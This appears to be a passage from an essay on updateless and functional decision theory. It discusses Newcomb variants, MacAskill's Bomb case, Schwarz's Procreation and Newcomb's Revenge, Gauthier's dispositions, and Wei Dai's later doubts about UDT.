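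The agent also cannot just refuse to calculate. *Notes on logical priors from the MIRI workshop* suggests that she should pay in the mugging but still work out the digit if someone offers her an ordinary bet on it. She then needs a way to tell which decisions should depend on the answer.

### The agent who can work out the prediction

Gary Drescher described a form of Newcomb's problem in which extra computing power leaves the agent worse off. The predictor relies on a general understanding of how the agent decides and how much she can compute, and doesn't simulate her. The agent follows UDT and can simulate the predictor in full. She works out what the prediction was and then treats it as settled, so she takes both boxes whichever prediction she finds. The predictor foresees this and leaves the closed box empty, so the agent gets $1,000. An agent who couldn't run the simulation would have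 taken only the closed box and found $1,000,000 in it.

Choosing a policy for every observation does not solve this problem, because the agent learned about the prediction by thinking. She would need to choose how to respond to the results of her calculations before calculating. But she can't choose well without some calculation, and nobody has a satisfactory account of how much she should do.

The same difficulty affects bargaining. In *Agent-Simulates-Predictor Variant of the Prisoner's Dilemma*, two players each write down a whole number from 0 to 10, and each receives that many dollars if the numbers add up to 10 or less. A human who knows that his opponent is an excellent predictor writes 9. The opponent foresees this and writes 1, since any higher number would leave it with nothing. The better predictor gets $1 and the human gets $9. If both players try the human's strategy, they both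 write 9 and get nothing. Each player has an incentive to settle on a demand before thinking about the other player.

More power doesn't always hurt the agent. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* studies formal versions of the problem, building on a model by Vladimir Slepnev in which one side has more computing power and the other has stronger axioms. A proof-based version of UDT takes one box in one set-up and both boxes in another.

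### Bomb

MacAskill argues against judging acts by earlier beliefs with an example involving two open boxes, Left and Right. Taking Right costs $100. Taking Left costs nothing, but Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. A long-dead predictor simulated you and put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted you would take Right. She is wrong once in a trillion trillion predictions. She left a note saying she predicted Right. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation.

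CDT and EDT recommend paying the $100. MacAskill points out that FDT recommends taking Left, and UDT does too on the same reading of the case, in which the simulated person also faces a bomb. This violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs: if you are certain what your situation is and what each act will bring you, you should choose the act that brings you the most. One-boxing with a visible million and paying Omega also violate it, but there the agent loses only money, while in Bomb the agent dies in agony.

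Let B be the sum of money whose loss would be as bad for you as burning. If your policy is to take Left even when you see the bomb, you burn only if the predictor errs, so the policy has an expected cost of B ÷ 10²⁴. A policy of taking Right costs almost exactly $100. Right is therefore the better policy only if B is more than $10²⁶, about a trillion times the world's annual economic output. If B is $1 billion, Right becomes the better policy when the predictor's error rate rises above one in ten million. With the same B and a predictor who is right 99% of the time, taking Left would have an expected cost of $10 million, and even UDT would have you pay the $100.

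Demski defends taking Left by comparing the person who sees the bomb to a gambler who has just lost a bet at excellent odds. The bet was still good, and it would be strange to call it irrational because it lost. He adds that anyone who states a decision problem should be able to say how people come to face it. If many people go through the whole procedure that leads to Bomb, those who would take Left almost never see a bomb, while the others almost always lose $100.

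Bomb is so difficult because you still have a decision to make, and the comparison with the gambler leaves this out. The gambler has nothing left to decide once he has lost his money, but you can still walk away unharmed for $100. An argument for taking Left must therefore show both that it was the better policy beforehand and that you have a reason to carry it out after learning that you are in the one case where it kills you.

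What the simulation saw also matters. Another comment on MacAskill's essay points out that if the simulated person saw no bomb, you know you are not the simulation because you see one. The best policy is then to take Left if you see no bomb and Right if you see one, so UDT recommends saving yourself. If the simulated person did see a bomb, you might be that person. Someone who cares only about herself will still take Right, because if she is the simulation, she is about to end and loses nothing by choosing it. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, since it assigns utilities to whole histories of the world without marking any person in them as "me".

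Readers who find it incredible that anyone should take Left may also be doubting the story. Someone who really found such a note would have much better reason to think she had been misled about the predictor than to believe that its error rate was one in a trillion trillion. But the principle still conflicts with the policy if a critic makes the predictor less reliable and the harm less terrible. Defenders have not changed their minds, and one essay from August 2025 attributes many criticisms of FDT to confusion about Newcomb-like problems.

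### A choice shared with one's father

Schwarz's Procreation example tests both parts of the updateless approach. A man is deciding whether to have a child, and his father may have faced the same choice. Suppose that a life without a child would be worth 100 to him, a miserable life with one 40, and never existing 0. Let *q* be the probability that his father's decision came from the same function on the same input, and assume that he would have existed anyway if it didn't. On his starting beliefs, a policy of having the child is worth 40 and a policy of not having one is worth 100 × (1 − *q*), so having the child is better if *q* is above 0.6.

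An agent who took account of the logical correlation but also updated on his own existence would compare 40 with 100 and stay childless. The unwelcome advice depends on giving weight to a world in which he was never born.

A defender of UDT might say that the man's existence is like the visible million, a benefit he has because of how he decides. But the usual argument for one-boxing compares the winnings of people who all play the game. In Procreation, the men whose policy does badly are never born, so nobody ends up with less. Among the men who do exist, the childless are better off. The man can prefer the policy of having children only if he cares about his prospects from a standpoint before his own birth, which no one has ever occupied.

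### Resolutions and dispositions

An older tradition reaches many of the same policies without appealing to shared computation. David Gauthier argued in *Morals by Agreement* (1986) that you do better if you are disposed to cooperate with other cooperative people, as long as they can partly see what you are like. He held that if it is rational to have a disposition, it is rational to act on it. His 1994 paper *Assure and Threaten* proposed a stricter test, on which you should carry out a plan only if doing so leaves you better off than if you had never adopted it. By that test, you should leave the thousand when you can see the million, because without the plan you would probably have found an empty box. But you should refuse Omega after tails and take Right when you see the bomb, because in both cases carrying out the plan would leave you worse off than if you had never adopted it.

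Other versions don't include such a test. Schwarz groups FDT with Justin Fisher's "disposition-based decision theory" and the "cohesive expected utility theory" that Christopher Meacham considered in 2010. He says that on all three, you should choose an act if agents who do well are disposed to choose it. On these theories, you should pay Omega if you would have done well to bind yourself in advance to paying.

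With most predictors, your disposition helped cause the prediction, and this explains why a policy is profitable at least as well as logical correlation does. The explanation doesn't cover strangers who independently came to compute the same function, because neither one's disposition affects the other, but under UDT they would still cooperate.

The weak point is the step from a good disposition to a good act. MacAskill would evaluate each separately by its effects. He thinks defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even though a cooperative person is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others will trust her more readily. Schwarz makes a similar distinction. Someone who has bound herself to take one box carries out her earlier plan like an automaton, without making a decision when the moment comes.

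Schwarz also doubts that one-boxers have the better disposition. In a game he calls Newcomb's Revenge, you may take a closed box alone or together with a second box that visibly contains $1,000. The closed box contains $1,000,000 if and only if a demon found that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone should take both boxes in the new game. Committed two-boxers leave with $1,001,000 and committed one-boxers with $1,000. Schwarz sees no reason to expect one game more than the other. A commenter on his post replies that the original problem resembles everyday life, since people constantly judge each other's character to decide whom to trust, while demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz responds that real people also care about integrity, reputation and the welfare of others. He would rather build a causal decision theorist with such desires. An agent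 proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in, for example, would refuse a blackmailer for ordinary causal reasons.

*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment*, an essay from July 2026, keeps the updateless recommendations but explains them as something like cooperating with your past self. Paying Omega then looks like loyalty to a plan, which many people find easier to accept than a calculation about what would have happened if the coin had landed heads. But in Nesov's story, your past self had never heard of Omega and had made no plan. You would be honouring an agreement your past self would have wanted but never made, and a causal theorist can ask why that should bind you.

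### Which beliefs to start from

UDT's advice depends on the agent's starting beliefs, which she never revises when she compares policies. Some comments on *Counterfactual Mugging* introduce No-mega, a being who asks for nothing and gives $10,000 to anyone who would refuse to pay Omega. If the agent starts out believing that she will meet No-mega with probability *p* and Omega otherwise, a policy of paying Omega has an expected value of $4,950 × (1 − *p*) and a policy of refusing has an expected value of $10,000 × *p*. UDT therefore recommends paying only if *p* is below about 0.33.

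An agent who updates can ignore No-mega once she has met Omega, but an updateless agent has to keep using the value of *p* from before she met either of them. She also has to decide how far back to go in choosing her starting beliefs. If she starts out knowing the 10,000th digit of π, she will refuse to pay when it is even, but if she starts out uncertain about the digit, she will pay.

By 2023 Dai was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track. He thought work on it had mainly shown how much more puzzling decision theory is than people had realised. One of his doubts is that the form of UDT's utility function excludes people's selfish desires. Another is that people can't read their own source code, so it is unclear how they should reason about logical correlations with others.

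Dai also worries about mixed populations. Suppose 99% of players follow UDT, 1% follow CDT, and nobody can tell them apart. They are paired at random to play a prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs of the twin's dilemma. The UDT players do best as a group by cooperating, and they earn 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 on average. The CDT players defect and earn 0.99 × $1,001,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $991,000. Dai takes this to mean that a causal decision theorist would not always want to switch to UDT. One answer is that you always benefit when others wrongly believe that their choices are tied to yours.

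One reply to Dai is that an agent's starting beliefs must be subjective, because any set of them will serve the agent well in some universes and badly in others. Dai has said that he would find an arbitrary answer unsatisfying. If the reply is correct, two followers of UDT could make the same observations, agree about every fact, and still differ on whether to pay Omega. Further evidence could not resolve their disagreement, because neither would use it to revise the starting beliefs on which she based her policy.
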